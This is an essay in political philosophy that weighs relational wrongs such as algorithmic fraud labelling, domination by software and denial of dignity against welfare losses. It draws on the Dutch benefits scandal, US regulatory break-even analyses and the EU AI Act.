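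The usual tests for bias may miss such wrongs. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, built a mathematical model of a hiring market in which a firm offers a candidate only a low wage because it believes other firms would do the same. The firm has nothing against the candidate, who may be as skilled as people it treats better. Nobody makes a higher offer, so nobody finds out whether the belief was right. Fish and Stark call the result "blatantly" unfair, but show that it can pass the standard statistical tests, including comparisons between groups and comparisons with how the firm would have treated the same person if their race or sex had been different. One reason is that a firm can pass many such tests by treating everyone equally badly. The candidate does lose wages, however, so a welfarist could also object to this market.

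### Who dominates when software decides?

Domination requires someone who holds the power, and for Kolodny that must be an individual human being. In the Dutch affair, one such person was the employee who reviewed a parent's application and could record that parent as a fraudster. But this employee could not see why the model had picked the case, and presumably had no say over the indicators or the €3,000 rule. Pettit can say that the tax authority as a whole dominated the parents, while Kolodny would have to look for the managers and ministers who could have changed the rules.

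Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, offers Kolodny some support. He discusses "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots. He argues that when such a system has power over its users, this normally means that the people who designed or deployed it have that power. Relations with a company or a bot have so far been reducible to relations with the people who steer the company or who built or deployed the bot. Lazar explicitly excludes the models that governments use to analyse cases, so applying his argument to the Dutch tax authorities is an inference, but the reasoning seems to carry over.

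Grok does fit Lazar's definition and illustrates another of his points, that these systems also give some users power over others. His example of a company preventing this is Meta, which prevented one user's figure from entering another's personal space in its virtual world, so that nobody could grope anyone. A company that can remove an option like this is partly responsible when it leaves a similar one in place. With Grok, both the users who asked for the pictures and the managers who could have stopped them had power over the women.

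Lazar allows one exception. He thinks an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers can neither foresee nor control. His example is a language model trained to follow a list of written principles. The principles overlap and conflict, and the model does most of the interpreting. Lazar does not infer that the model is morally responsible, and he thinks the company also exercises power. But if he is right, a user may be subject to some decisions that no human made or could have predicted. On Kolodny's view, those decisions alone would not make the user anyone's inferior.

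Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that social media companies dominate their users in Pettit's sense, because executives can promote or bury content without answering to those users. Leaving a platform offers little escape, because it is hard to do and those who leave still live under politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect. Hamilton accepts that recent research has eased some fears that the platforms' algorithms radicalise people, but he thinks the executives' power is objectionable whether or not anyone uses it.

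Hamilton's example of a dominated individual is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and it is hard to put this man in the same class as the Dutch parents. Hamilton also concedes that newspapers and television may dominate people in the same way. His argument is therefore open to Simpson's objection that republicans find domination everywhere.

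It is also possible that nobody dominates. According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will, and that automated government could reduce domination by leaving less to officials' discretion and moods. But they add the conditions that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the system and be able to contest its decisions. The Dutch model met neither condition very well, so Sparks and Jayaram could agree with its critics.

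In *Dehumanising Borders*, Jason Branford (2026) imagines feudal lords who stop making decisions about their serfs' lives and leave them to the weather or a roll of the dice. The dice have no will, and no lord chooses what happens to any particular serf. But the lords could take the decisions back whenever they liked, and the serfs could not make them do so. This suggests that the people who dominate are those who can change or stop an AI system without having to answer to the people it decides about, a view that both Pettit and Kolodny could perhaps accept. Often they will work for the agency that uses the system. If the agency can't alter software it has bought, they may work for the developer as well.

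### People who can avoid the software

Kolodny's requirement is easier to meet if the comparison is between two people who are treated differently. In *Analog Privilege*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque uses the title phrase for an unearned ability to bypass AI and deal with human beings instead. One of her examples is software that tries to predict which parents will mistreat their children. It flags poor families who get mental health care through Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, while richer families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions do not appear in the data. On social media, automated systems moderate ordinary users' posts, while a select few users get human review.

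These cases involve plenty of measurable harm, since a false suspicion of child abuse is terrible for a family. But even if the software made no more mistakes than a person would, poor parents could still object that the state watches them for doing what richer parents do unobserved. Their complaint would be about their standing relative to other citizens, and it wouldn't depend on whether software can dominate anyone.

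Being dealt with by a machine is not always worse than being dealt with by a person. Lévesque points out that automated border gates began as a perk for frequent fliers, who were glad to avoid the queue for a human officer. She concludes that what matters is who has a choice. People are disadvantaged when they are shut out of a system that helps them or cannot leave one that polices them. A government could end the privilege of choosing by making the rich go through the same software as everyone else. This would not directly make anyone better off, but it might lead to the software improving quite quickly.

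### Could AI make border control less demeaning?

If human officials already treat people as inferiors, replacing them with AI might be an improvement. Branford considers this possibility for border control. According to figures he cites, Germany rejects about 22% of African visa applicants, compared with around 2% of North Americans and Australians. Applicants from different countries face different requirements for the same type of visa, and those with the greatest need often face the most demanding ones. Officials apply the criteria strictly, leave little room for people to explain their circumstances, and often refuse them without giving a specific reason. Branford thinks this treatment publicly shows less concern for some people than for others, regardless of how much it harms them.

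Treating every applicant as an individual would take a great many officials. AI could in principle do it cheaply. It doesn't get tired, and it could apply the same criteria to everybody, consider far more about each person's life than an official has time to read, and give reasons specific to each application. Rich countries could share the technology with poorer ones that can't afford more staff.

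Branford nevertheless rejects the idea, for two sorts of reason. The first sort concerns how the systems work. They learn from past decisions, which may have been discriminatory. They assess data about the applicant, supplemented with what is statistically likely for similar people, and applicants may be unable to find out why they were refused. These are serious problems, but human officials have versions of all of them, and the visa offices Branford describes are opaque and biased. The comparison depends on which is worse in practice, and he offers no measurements of that.

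Branford's other reasons would apply even to an unbiased system. He argues that treating someone as an equal means recognising that person's claims, and that AI can only imitate recognition. He supports this partly with descriptions of language models published between 2021 and 2024, so the point might need arguing again for later models. He also thinks that introducing AI damages an existing relationship. The border official works for a state that acts on behalf of its citizens, who could demand that it treat migrants better. Software makes these citizens harder to see, and lets them suppose that an objective procedure has made the decision for them.

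That last worry is plausible, but it concerns what citizens will do once the software is in place, and they might find it easier to demand reform of a system that applies one written set of criteria than of thousands of separate officials. An applicant with an urgent reason to travel might also reasonably prefer a fair hearing from a machine to a careless one from an equal. Branford's objection is strongest when software makes the whole decision and the applicant has no person to turn to. He does not object outright to more limited uses, such as catching officials' mistakes, though he warns that officials tend to defer to a computer's answer and may come to see the applicant as a score. He also mentions two arrangements that could answer the charge that the state has imposed AI on migrants: letting applicants choose it freely, or using it only to review cases a human official has already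 refused.

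## Can these wrongs be counted as losses of welfare?

A welfarist can agree that the Dutch state wronged the parents it accused and still rely on the welfare total. Being under an official's control, or labelled a probable cheat, is bad for a person, so it belongs in the total along with illness and poverty. If today's figures leave it out, economists should collect better ones. Policy B did badly against Policy A because the example put each claimant's loss at one day of healthy life. If the label were as bad as losing a month of healthy life, the two policies would be about equal.

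Counting relational wrongs as losses of welfare is a better reply than denying that there is anything wrong with having a kindly master, because it lets officials take these wrongs seriously and compare them with deaths. If someone refuses to put a number on them, officials may count them as zero. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether equal relations matter because they are good for the people in them, because they are good in themselves, or because people owe them to one another. Many relational egalitarians accept more than one of these reasons.

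### Equal relations as good for people

Scheffler thinks that living in a society of equals is good for people both in itself and through its effects. Loidl (2025), in *On the Nature, Value, and Justification of Egalitarian Social Relations*, quotes Scheffler's list of the damage that hierarchies do. They undermine some people's self-respect and encourage "an insidious sense of superiority" in others. Hierarchies also depend on myths, which makes it harder for people to be truthful with one another. A welfarist can count all of this as lost welfare, including the damage to the people at the top.

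If only the effects mattered, though, a hierarchy that left everyone just as happy would be no worse than equality. A welfarist can avoid this conclusion by adding equal standing to the list of things that make a life good, which philosophers call an objective list. *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill 2008) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who allowed that being servile may be bad for people even if it frustrates none of their desires and makes them feel no worse. If so, servility belongs on the corresponding list of bad things.

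Cossette-Lefebvre (2022), in *Cosmopolitanism and Social Equality*, uses ideas from Andrea Sangiovanni to develop one argument for putting equal standing on the list of welfare goods. To get the full good of friendship, raising children or mastering a skill, a person has to see these pursuits as her own and herself as worthy of them. She learns to see herself that way partly from how others treat her. But a black woman with loving friends and family might keep a secure sense of herself in a racist society, and the argument would then imply that the racism around her isn't bad for her.

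Cossette-Lefebvre therefore ends with a simpler claim, that equal relationships are part of a good human life whatever else they lead to. In an example adapted from Robert Nozick, castaways on separate islands, each with plenty to live on, find radios and start talking. Their lives are better for it, and a castaway who refuses to use the radio is missing something. This makes it plausible that relationships are part of a good life. It gives weaker support to the claim that they must be equal, since a lonely castaway might reasonably prefer talking to someone bossy to talking to no one.

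Once equality is on the list of goods that make up welfare, the other goods on it can outweigh equality. Lippert-Rasmussen has raised this as a problem, which Cossette-Lefebvre illustrates with a learned artist who treats other people as inferiors. If beauty and knowledge are also on the list, the artist may have a better life than someone who treats everybody as an equal but knows little and makes nothing. But the same feature makes the list useful to a welfarist comparing Policy A with Policy B, because enough extra years of life can then make up for a loss of standing.

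### Equal relations as good in themselves

O'Neill, who holds that equal relations are valuable in themselves, compares two societies. The first is affluent but class-ridden, with servility and exploitation, and half its people have a welfare of 100 while half have 150. In the second, everyone has a welfare of 99 and nobody is servile. O'Neill says an egalitarian can prefer the second society even though everyone in it is worse off, but admits that this may sound counterintuitive.

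No welfarist can agree, but a consequentialist could. Consequentialists think that people should bring about the best outcome they can, and they may disagree about what makes outcomes good. One who shared O'Neill's preference might score an outcome like this:

V = W + kR

Here W is average welfare, R measures how equal people's relations are, and k is the welfare value of one unit of R. Average welfare in the class-ridden society is 125, so anyone who prefers the equal society must think that ending the servility is worth more than 26 units of welfare per person, about a fifth of the average. The formula is not O'Neill's, and he proposes no value for k, but he says that equality is only one value among others and need not always outweigh the rest.

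It is hard to see where a value for k could come from. Tomlin (2015), in *What is the point of egalitarian social relationships?*, raises a more basic objection. As Cossette-Lefebvre reports it, if we ask O'Neill why equal relationships are so good, the answer will be that "they just are". Tomlin can make sense of the Grand Canyon having value independent of people, since turning it into a giant car park would seem disrespectful even if it made everyone in the world a tiny bit better off. But human relationships are so bound up with people's lives that it is odd to value them apart from the people in them.

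Gideon Elford gives an example that might help O'Neill. Some students are always polite to their college's cleaning staff but privately regard them as servants. The cleaners believe the students see them as equals and never find out otherwise. Elford thinks something is bad here although it is bad for nobody. Cossette-Lefebvre agrees that something is bad but replies that our concern is for the cleaners and their status, which seems right. If the cleaners have the complaint, the example supports either a longer objective list or the view that the students owe them something.

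### Equal relations as something people owe one another

Christian Schemmel, quoted by Loidl, says that unequal relationships may be bad for people but are also objectionable because "they constitute unjust treatment". Loidl reads Lippert-Rasmussen as finding relational egalitarianism most plausible as a requirement of fairness. Scheffler adds to his claims about human flourishing a rule that when people in a relationship make decisions, the comparably important interests of each should have a comparably significant influence. A benefits agency that disregards what claimants say about their own cases breaks this rule, regardless of how its decisions affect their welfare.

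A welfarist can still put a number on such a wrong, just as a court sets damages for libel. It is less clear whether that number would represent what people complain about.

### What surveys can measure

If low standing lowers welfare through its effects, researchers can look for those effects. Psychologists ask people how often others discriminate against them, and compare the answers with measures of depression or satisfaction with life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, talking to old people in institutions as if they were children has documented consequences for their well-being, health and even death rates. A welfarist could include these effects directly in an expected-welfare calculation.

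It is difficult to work out from a correlation how much a particular wrong reduces someone's welfare. Someone who is already depressed may notice more slights, so part of the association could run the other way. A correlation also measures how closely two scores move together in a population, which doesn't show how bad a fraud label is compared with losing a year of life. And surveys record only the discrimination that people perceive. A woman whose application was ranked last by a computer may not know it, and would then answer the questions as if nothing had happened.

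People who have little hope of being treated better may also stop wanting it, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Suppose one claimant has dealt with the benefits office for twenty years, expects the staff to take her for a liar, and shrugs when the letter comes. Another was a manager until last spring and is outraged by it. A survey would record a large welfare loss for the former manager and hardly any for the other woman. A government that followed the survey would spend more on protecting people who are used to respect than on protecting those who have gone without it the longest.

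An objective list avoids this, because it counts the two women's loss of standing equally whatever they feel. But then the government can't use their feelings to measure the loss, and someone has to choose a weight. Asking people how much money or life they would give up to remove the label doesn't solve the problem, because the woman who shrugs might give up nothing. Governments sometimes try to price dignity, and any method that relies on what people say they want will have this problem.

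### Does a welfare loss explain who owes what to whom?

Suppose a government settles on a figure anyway, and decides that the label takes a month of healthy life from each claimant. The same people might lose as much to a bad flu season. Judged by total welfare, the government should spend equally to prevent either loss. But claimants can demand an explanation and an apology from the agency, which they couldn't sensibly demand from a virus.

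Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, distinguish directed from undirected duties. An agent owes a directed duty to particular people and wrongs them by breaking it. An undirected duty, such as a general duty to do good, need not be owed to anyone in particular. A loss of welfare gives everybody who could prevent it an undirected reason to do so. The loss doesn't single out the benefits agency or explain why the agency has to answer to the claimant.

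Welfarists can reasonably answer that agencies probably make fewer mistakes when they must explain themselves, which is a reason to set up courts, complaints procedures and a habit of apologising. This accounts for much of what people expect from officials. However, it makes the claimant's right to an apology depend on how useful a system of apologies is to everyone. If the system stopped being useful, she would have no complaint on this view, though most people would presumably think she still had one.

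The distinction matters for the choice between the policies because the government runs the fraud system. Policy B would stop the government from wronging people, whereas Policy A, we can suppose, would protect people from a danger that private companies create. The welfare total is the same whoever is responsible for a loss. But someone who thinks in terms of claims will say that the government can't treat its own victims as one more group it might help.

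### Demeaning one person to protect two

If demeaning someone is simply bad, whether for her or for the world, then two cases of it are worse than one. Suppose two officials are each about to denounce a different innocent family to the local newspaper as cheats. Their manager could stop them by denouncing a third innocent family himself, which would satisfy the newspaper. If the families would suffer equally and nothing else is affected, he should do it according to an account that adds up the badness.

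Following Lippert-Rasmussen, Cossette-Lefebvre distinguishes a duty to treat others as equals in one's own dealings from a duty to promote equal relations in general. The first forbids the manager's denunciation. The second may permit it, since it leaves more people standing as equals, but Cossette-Lefebvre expects that relational egalitarians will usually find that permission unacceptable. A welfarist can rightly point out that in practice a manager who did such things would destroy trust in the agency, so the denunciation would rarely increase total welfare. On this argument, though, the third family's protection depends on people finding out what the manager did.

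The two families the manager does not protect could complain as well. They might ask why avoiding wrongdoing himself should matter more than protecting their good name. He can answer that the officials are the ones who would wrong them, but this answer gets less convincing as the numbers grow. If he could protect 500,000 families, many people would want him to give in. The example shows that a claim works differently from an amount of badness, but not that claims are absolute.

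Something similar could happen in content moderation. A stricter filter might catch more of the abuse aimed at two minorities, but only by flagging harmless posts from a third minority, as if its members were habitually abusive. Few people would think a company could decide whether to use the filter just by counting the users it helps and harms.

### Can compensation cancel the wrong?

If a relational wrong is a loss of welfare, an equal gain should make up for it. But if a parent whom the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused won enough in a lottery the next day to be as well off as before, the authorities would still owe her something. Schmidt and Barrett note that justice may require the wrongdoer to pay, whereas for duties of beneficence it doesn't usually matter where the money comes from.

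Suppose an agency compensates a claimant in advance, depositing a generous sum in her account and then recording her as a fraud without asking her. She ends up better off overall, but her complaint is, if anything, stronger, because the agency has treated her good name as though it were for sale. If she had agreed to the arrangement, as people agree to be made fools of on television, it would be much harder to say that the agency wronged her. Her consent therefore matters much more than the size of the payment.

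Compensation can still have a point. A payment that comes with an apology can be a way of admitting the wrong, though a very small one can be a fresh insult. A welfarist might also stop treating the wrong as a loss of welfare and use the number only as a rough measure of how seriously to take the wrong. That would be sensible with a limited budget, but the number could no longer come from surveys of well-being.

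### Equality and the long-term future

Even a generous figure for standing would not help Policy B much if the catastrophe were human extinction. Schmidt and Barrett discuss longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral priorities. They report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, or about 10,000 for each person alive now. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth

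10¹⁴ × 1/1,000,000 = 100,000,000 expected lives.

That is 200 lives for each of the 500,000 claimants, and nobody would say that a fraud label is as bad as losing 200 lives. The calculation assumes that it is a loss if people never come to exist, which some philosophers deny. On that assumption, counting standing as welfare makes no practical difference.

Schmidt and Barrett nevertheless argue, partly on empirical grounds, that equality and concern for the long-term future conflict less than they seem to. They claim that people who benefit from unjust inequalities of power tend to shape institutions to suit themselves, which makes the institutions harder to improve. More equal societies may be less open to capture by elites and better at dealing with long-term risks. Work on AI safety might also reduce algorithmic discrimination. Schmidt and Barrett call some of these points speculative and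 mention that the economist Tyler Cowen thinks economic growth matters far more to the long term than equality does. Their argument is more persuasive about the general design of institutions than about a choice like that between the two policies, since ending one fraud system would probably do very little to prevent extinction.

The philosophical part of their argument depends on what kind of duty equality involves. An undirected duty to promote equal relations would also cover relations among future people, so preventing domination in later centuries would be a longtermist aim. But this duty has odd implications. If it is only a duty to reduce bad relations, extinction would fulfil it completely, because nobody would be left to dominate. Schmidt and Barrett raise the same problem about reducing injustice, and expect many readers to reject any view with that result, even though other duties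 could outweigh this one. If it is instead a duty to increase the amount of equality, a large country would seem more just than a small one merely because more people live there.

If equality is something people owe one another, the conflict with longtermism is harder to remove. O'Neill holds that egalitarian objections don't apply between groups that cannot interact, such as ourselves and Inca peasants. The Blog of the APA's *Relational Egalitarianism Is Not About Egalitarian Relationships* (2021) observes that relationships are reciprocal, and people a thousand years from now can do nothing to us. But we can do a great deal to them, and Schmidt and Barrett cite work arguing that each generation dominates the next. Future people might therefore have claims on us if they are going to exist. It is much harder to see how we could owe it to them to bring them into existence, because if humanity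 dies out, we will have wronged nobody by failing to create them. A relational egalitarian who thinks in terms of claims can set aside the 100 million expected lives on these grounds, but not the deaths of people already alive.

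## How do governments weigh dignity and rights against deaths?

When a government chooses between two policies, it implicitly puts a value on treating claimants equally, even though people who think officials owe them equal treatment may not want to give it a number. American regulators have faced versions of this problem for years, because a federal agency generally has to show that a major rule's benefits justify its costs before issuing it, and some rules exist mainly to protect people from abuse or humiliation. The European Union's AI Act takes another approach. It requires companies to manage risks to people's rights together with risks to their health and safety, without converting either into money.

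### Human dignity in American regulation

In January 2011 President Obama issued Executive Order 13563, which directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as they can. The order also lets them consider, and discuss in words, values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify", such as fairness, equity and human dignity (Federal Register, 2011). Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, ran the White House office that reviews regulations when the order came out. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he writes that some of these terms had long played a role in regulation, but "human dignity" was entirely new. The order does not require agencies to consider dignity, and it does not specify how much cost a gain in dignity can justify.

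Obama's order still appears to be in force, though the Trump administration has changed much of the policy around it. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro 2025) reports that President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which requires benefit-cost analysis, remains in effect. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order updating the regulatory review process (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). In February 2025 the White House budget office withdrew Biden's detailed guidance and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi 2026) says the administration has told agencies to decide which rules to cut back by whether a statute requires them, regardless of costs and benefits.

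Shapiro also describes an October 2025 White House memo that lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". People can therefore cite unquantified values to support abolishing a protection as easily as to support creating one.

### The prison rape rule

The Department of Justice's *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012) cover staffing, searches, training and the handling of complaints. The department estimated that full nationwide compliance would cost $468.5 million a year. It did not forecast how many rapes the standards would prevent, so it used break-even analysis to work out how many they would have to prevent to be worth their cost.

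The department first valued preventing the most serious category of abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for each adult victim and $675,000 for each juvenile, with smaller sums for lesser abuse. More than 209,400 people suffered sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. At these values, the standards would break even if they reduced the yearly number of victims by 1,671, which is less than 1%. The department thought it reasonable to expect at least that large a reduction.

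The department wrote that sexual violence offends human dignity but did not put a monetary value on this in its calculations. It added that the true break-even point would be lower if it could count such harms. The rule passed without counting them, so nobody had to decide how much dignity was worth.

Sunstein broadly approves of the analysis but thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent 1,671 cases. He also criticizes the $310,000 figure, which came from a survey that asked people in one region what they would pay to prevent a rape. Agencies normally value a risk by what people would pay to reduce their own exposure to it. That method would work badly here too, because prisoners have little money and what they would pay would not reflect how much rape damages their lives. He concludes that the higher figure, based on what the legal system awards to victims, was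 probably the best available.

### The wheelchair-accessible toilet rule

The department had less information in 2010, when it revised its rules on access for disabled people. Sunstein reprints part of its analysis. One rule required single-user public toilet rooms to have enough floor space for a wheelchair user to move onto the toilet from the side, which is the safest way and often lets the person do it without help.

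For toilets with doors that open outwards, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by $454 million, or about $32.6 million a year when spread over 54 years. The department expected disabled people to use the newly accessible toilets 677 million times a year:

$32,600,000 ÷ 677,000,000 ≈ $0.048

The requirement's benefits would equal its costs if users valued the extra safety, the independence and avoiding stigma and humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. Doors that open inwards take up space, which makes the alterations more expensive, and far fewer people would benefit. The shortfall for those doors was $19.14 million a year for 8.7 million visits, or about $2.20 a visit.

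In this case the argument depended on the unpriced benefits, and few people would dispute a figure as small as 5 cents. Sunstein warns, however, that almost any cost looks small when an agency divides it finely enough. An employee who uses the toilet twice a day for 300 days makes 600 visits a year, so $2 a visit comes to $1,200. That may well be worth paying, but it needs more defence than $2 does. Policy A can look trivial for the same reason if someone describes it as two and a half minutes of extra life per person instead of 1,000 expected deaths averted.

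The department also tried to estimate the value of avoiding stigma from how people behave. In one study, about 80% of disabled passengers chose a separate dial-a-ride service when they could also have used regular public transport. The department supposed that some of the other 20% wanted to avoid the stigma of segregated transport, and it converted the proportion into a premium on the value of people's time:

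1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, or 25% extra

Adding this premium reduced the combined shortfall on the four most problematic requirements from $975 million to $794 million. The department admitted that the formula might be too simple and left it out of the main analysis. That seems wise, because some of the 80% may have hated the separate service but been unable to walk to a bus stop, and the formula counts them as if they didn't mind.

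### Should dignity have a price?

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, the legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky thinks that agencies should take dignity into account but not price it. Bayefsky points out that the 5 cents covers safety and independence as well as stigma, so researchers who found that people would pay more than this to use the toilets still would not know what dignity was worth. Dignity may be harder to price separately than, say, a park, because it overlaps so much with liberty and equality. Bayefsky also thinks agencies should resist carrying a price over from one context to another, such as by using a figure from prisons in a rule about medical records.

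Bayefsky's more fundamental objection is that putting a price on dignity gives it the wrong kind of value, whatever the amount. When someone buys a commodity, the price is supposed to be equivalent to it, so there is nothing left to regret. When a government decides that protecting someone's dignity would cost too much, it leaves a real loss uncompensated, and Bayefsky wants the analysis to recognize that loss. She proposes that agencies put the dollar cost beside a specific description of what is at stake. For the toilets, the description might be that a woman at work has to ask a colleague to lift her onto the seat.

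An agency that approves a rule on these terms still implies that the dignity is worth at least what the rule costs. Bayefsky anticipates this objection and replies that weighing dignity against money expresses something different from putting a price on it. That may be right, but the reply is more about what a decision expresses than about which decision to make. An agency could describe the indignity of a fraud label perfectly and still not know whether to prefer Policy B.

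In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, another legal scholar, Eric Posner, recommends Bayefsky's article but worries about how agencies would use the idea. He notes that pollution sends people to hospital for undignified procedures, and that people maimed in car accidents also lose dignity. If such losses could justify a rule that failed the usual cost-benefit test, he writes, "there would be little left of cost-benefit analysis". He suspects that agencies can put a price on dignity at least sometimes.

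Posner reports that one of Bayefsky's examples is an official analysis of a pollution rule that mentions the loss of dignity in a slow death. A billion people dying of an engineered disease would lose dignity in that sense, so an agency could invoke dignity in favour of Policy A as well, which is a problem for the comparison between the two policies. Bayefsky's demand for specific descriptions helps. Dying helplessly in a crowded hospital is terrible, but it does not by itself mean that anyone has treated the patient as an inferior, whereas applying the fraud label to claimants does treat them as inferiors. A careful description can show which policy addresses a relational wrong, but not how much the wrong matters.

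Sunstein agrees with Bayefsky that human goods differ in kind, but he thinks agencies can use numbers without denying this. People already spend particular amounts on their children, their safety and their own dignity without thinking these are the same kind of thing. A government also spends a particular amount on each, and is more likely to be consistent and accountable if it says how much. This argument is practical and does not settle whether such goods are comparable at all. Sunstein allows that some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, may rule out this sort of calculation. He doesn't think this exception covers rules about prisons or disabled access, where some trade-off is unavoidable.

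Sunstein doesn't treat willingness to pay as decisive either. Suppose wheelchair users would each pay $200 a year for access to public toilets. Providing the access and charging them for it would make no sense, because a law against discrimination isn't meant to sell equal treatment to those who can afford it. Their willingness to pay $200 also doesn't mean that the access is worth only $200 to them.

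In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) propose also counting the welfare that people lose when a policy offends their moral values, measured by what they would pay to avoid the loss. Policy B would then get some credit for the distress of citizens who are ashamed of how their government treats claimants. But other citizens might be pleased to see claimants under suspicion, and it isn't obvious how to count the first group's feelings and ignore the second's. Posner and Sunstein say that preventing such losses is not the main reason to protect moral values. A relational egalitarian would agree, since the claimants' complaint does not depend on how many people sympathize with them.

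### Break-even analysis for Policy A and Policy B

When an agency can't put a figure on a benefit, Sunstein recommends estimating the lowest or highest value it could plausibly have by comparing the benefit with others that already have prices. The most useful comparison is with the "value of a statistical life". If people will each pay about $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, 100,000 people will together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Sunstein suggests that this figure can serve as a ceiling for harms that fall short of death.

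The unknown benefit in the choice between the two policies is what ending the fraud label is worth to each claimant. Call this *v* and measure it in years of healthy life. The policies break even when

500,000 × v = life-years that Policy A is expected to save

In the original example, Policy A averts 1,000 expected deaths, or 40,000 life-years. The break-even value for each claimant is therefore

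40,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.08 years, or about 29 days

The previous estimate of the claimants' measured welfare loss was one day each, so standing would have to account for the other 28.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions about Policy A. If the policy lowers the risk by one in ten thousand, it averts 100 times as many expected deaths. If the catastrophe is human extinction and a trillion future lives count, a reduction of one in a million saves a million expected lives. The last column below uses a value of $9 million for each expected death.

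| Assumptions about Policy A | Expected lives saved | Life-years saved | Break-even value per claimant | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion deaths, risk falls by 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 29 days | $18,000 |
| 1 billion deaths, risk falls by 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 4,000,000 | 8 years | $1.8 million |
| Extinction, 1 trillion future lives count, risk falls by 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 80 years | $18 million |

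The table counts 40 years for each future life, to match the other rows. Counting a whole life of 80 years would double the last break-even value in years.

There is a reasonable case for Policy B in the first row. The official American values that Sunstein lists include $430 for an emergency visit for asthma and $21,000 for a hospital admission for chronic lung disease. The figures are from different years and the match is rough, but Policy B is the better choice if having the state treat you as a probable cheat, with no real way to appeal, is about as bad as a hospital stay for a lung condition. Many people would accept that comparison, particularly if the label lasted for years.

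Policy B is much harder to defend in the second row. The $1.8 million value is nearly four times the Justice Department's highest figure for the rape of an adult prisoner, and hardly anyone would say that the label is worse than rape. In the third row, 80 years is twice what each claimant could lose by dying, if claimants also have about 40 years left. That exceeds Sunstein's ceiling, so someone who accepts the ceiling can't choose Policy B. The ceiling can be disputed, since people have risked their lives to escape slavery, but a fraud label that ends in a refund is much less serious than slavery.

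The official can also calculate how much Policy A would have to lower the risk to match the benefit of ending the label. Suppose that ending the label is worth six months of healthy life to each claimant, or 250,000 life-years in all. Policy A would then have to avert 6,250 expected deaths, which means lowering the risk by 6.25 in a million. So an official who is fairly sure about the label, and counts only people now alive, needs to know whether Policy A lowers the risk by more than that.

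Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an event that has never happened. Sunstein discusses a similar difficulty with financial regulation. If a rule costs $5 billion and a crash would cost $150 billion, the rule has to lower the chance of a crash by one in thirty to break even, which he says seems both high and speculative for a single rule. Some estimates of the cost of a crash are at least 20 times higher. He accepts that break-even analysis in such cases may be little more than a hunch, although officials at least have to state what they would have to believe. In the choice between these two policies, the effect on the risk of catastrophe may well be harder to quantify than the effect on dignity, although people usually assume that deaths are the precise side of the comparison.

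### Rights as risks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk. One high-risk category is software that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. This category would probably include the system in Policy B.

Under the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk "acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This resembles the expected-welfare formula, but the Act sets no units for severity and no exact threshold for acceptable risk. The company makes this judgement first, which ought to worry anyone concerned about domination, because other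 people will have to live with the remaining risk.

The digital rights organisation Access Now objected to this kind of approach before the Commission had published its draft. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021), it argued that rights are not negotiable and that companies must respect them whatever the level of risk. If an engineer reduces the chance that a machine will burn someone from 2% to 1%, everyone who uses it is safer. If a company similarly reduces the share of claimants whom its software flags without good reason to 1%, that still leaves 5,000 people out of 500,000, each with as strong a complaint as before. Some violations are also part of a system's design rather than accidents. The Dutch tax authorities' model discriminated by nationality because someone had included it as an indicator.

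There is still a good case for the Act's approach. Before a system is in use, nobody knows which people it will wrong, and a developer can only make such wrongs less likely. A rule against any chance of violating a right would prohibit every such system and every human official. European courts already allow governments to limit many rights, such as privacy, when the limit is necessary and proportionate, though they treat a few, such as freedom from torture, as absolute.

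The Act also does not make a violation lawful just because the company judged the risk acceptable. Its preamble says that classing a system as high-risk does not imply that using it is lawful under other EU legislation. A claimant can still complain under discrimination and data protection laws. So it seems fairer to read "acceptable" as a condition for putting the system on the market than as permission to wrong a certain number of people. How well this protects people depends on whether they find out and complain in time. In the Dutch case, the regulator issued its fine about three years after the tax authorities stopped using the nationality indicator.

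Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They have to describe which groups it will affect, what specific harms these people may suffer and how they can complain. This is quite close to what Bayefsky wants from American agencies, since it requires a description of the harms rather than a monetary value.

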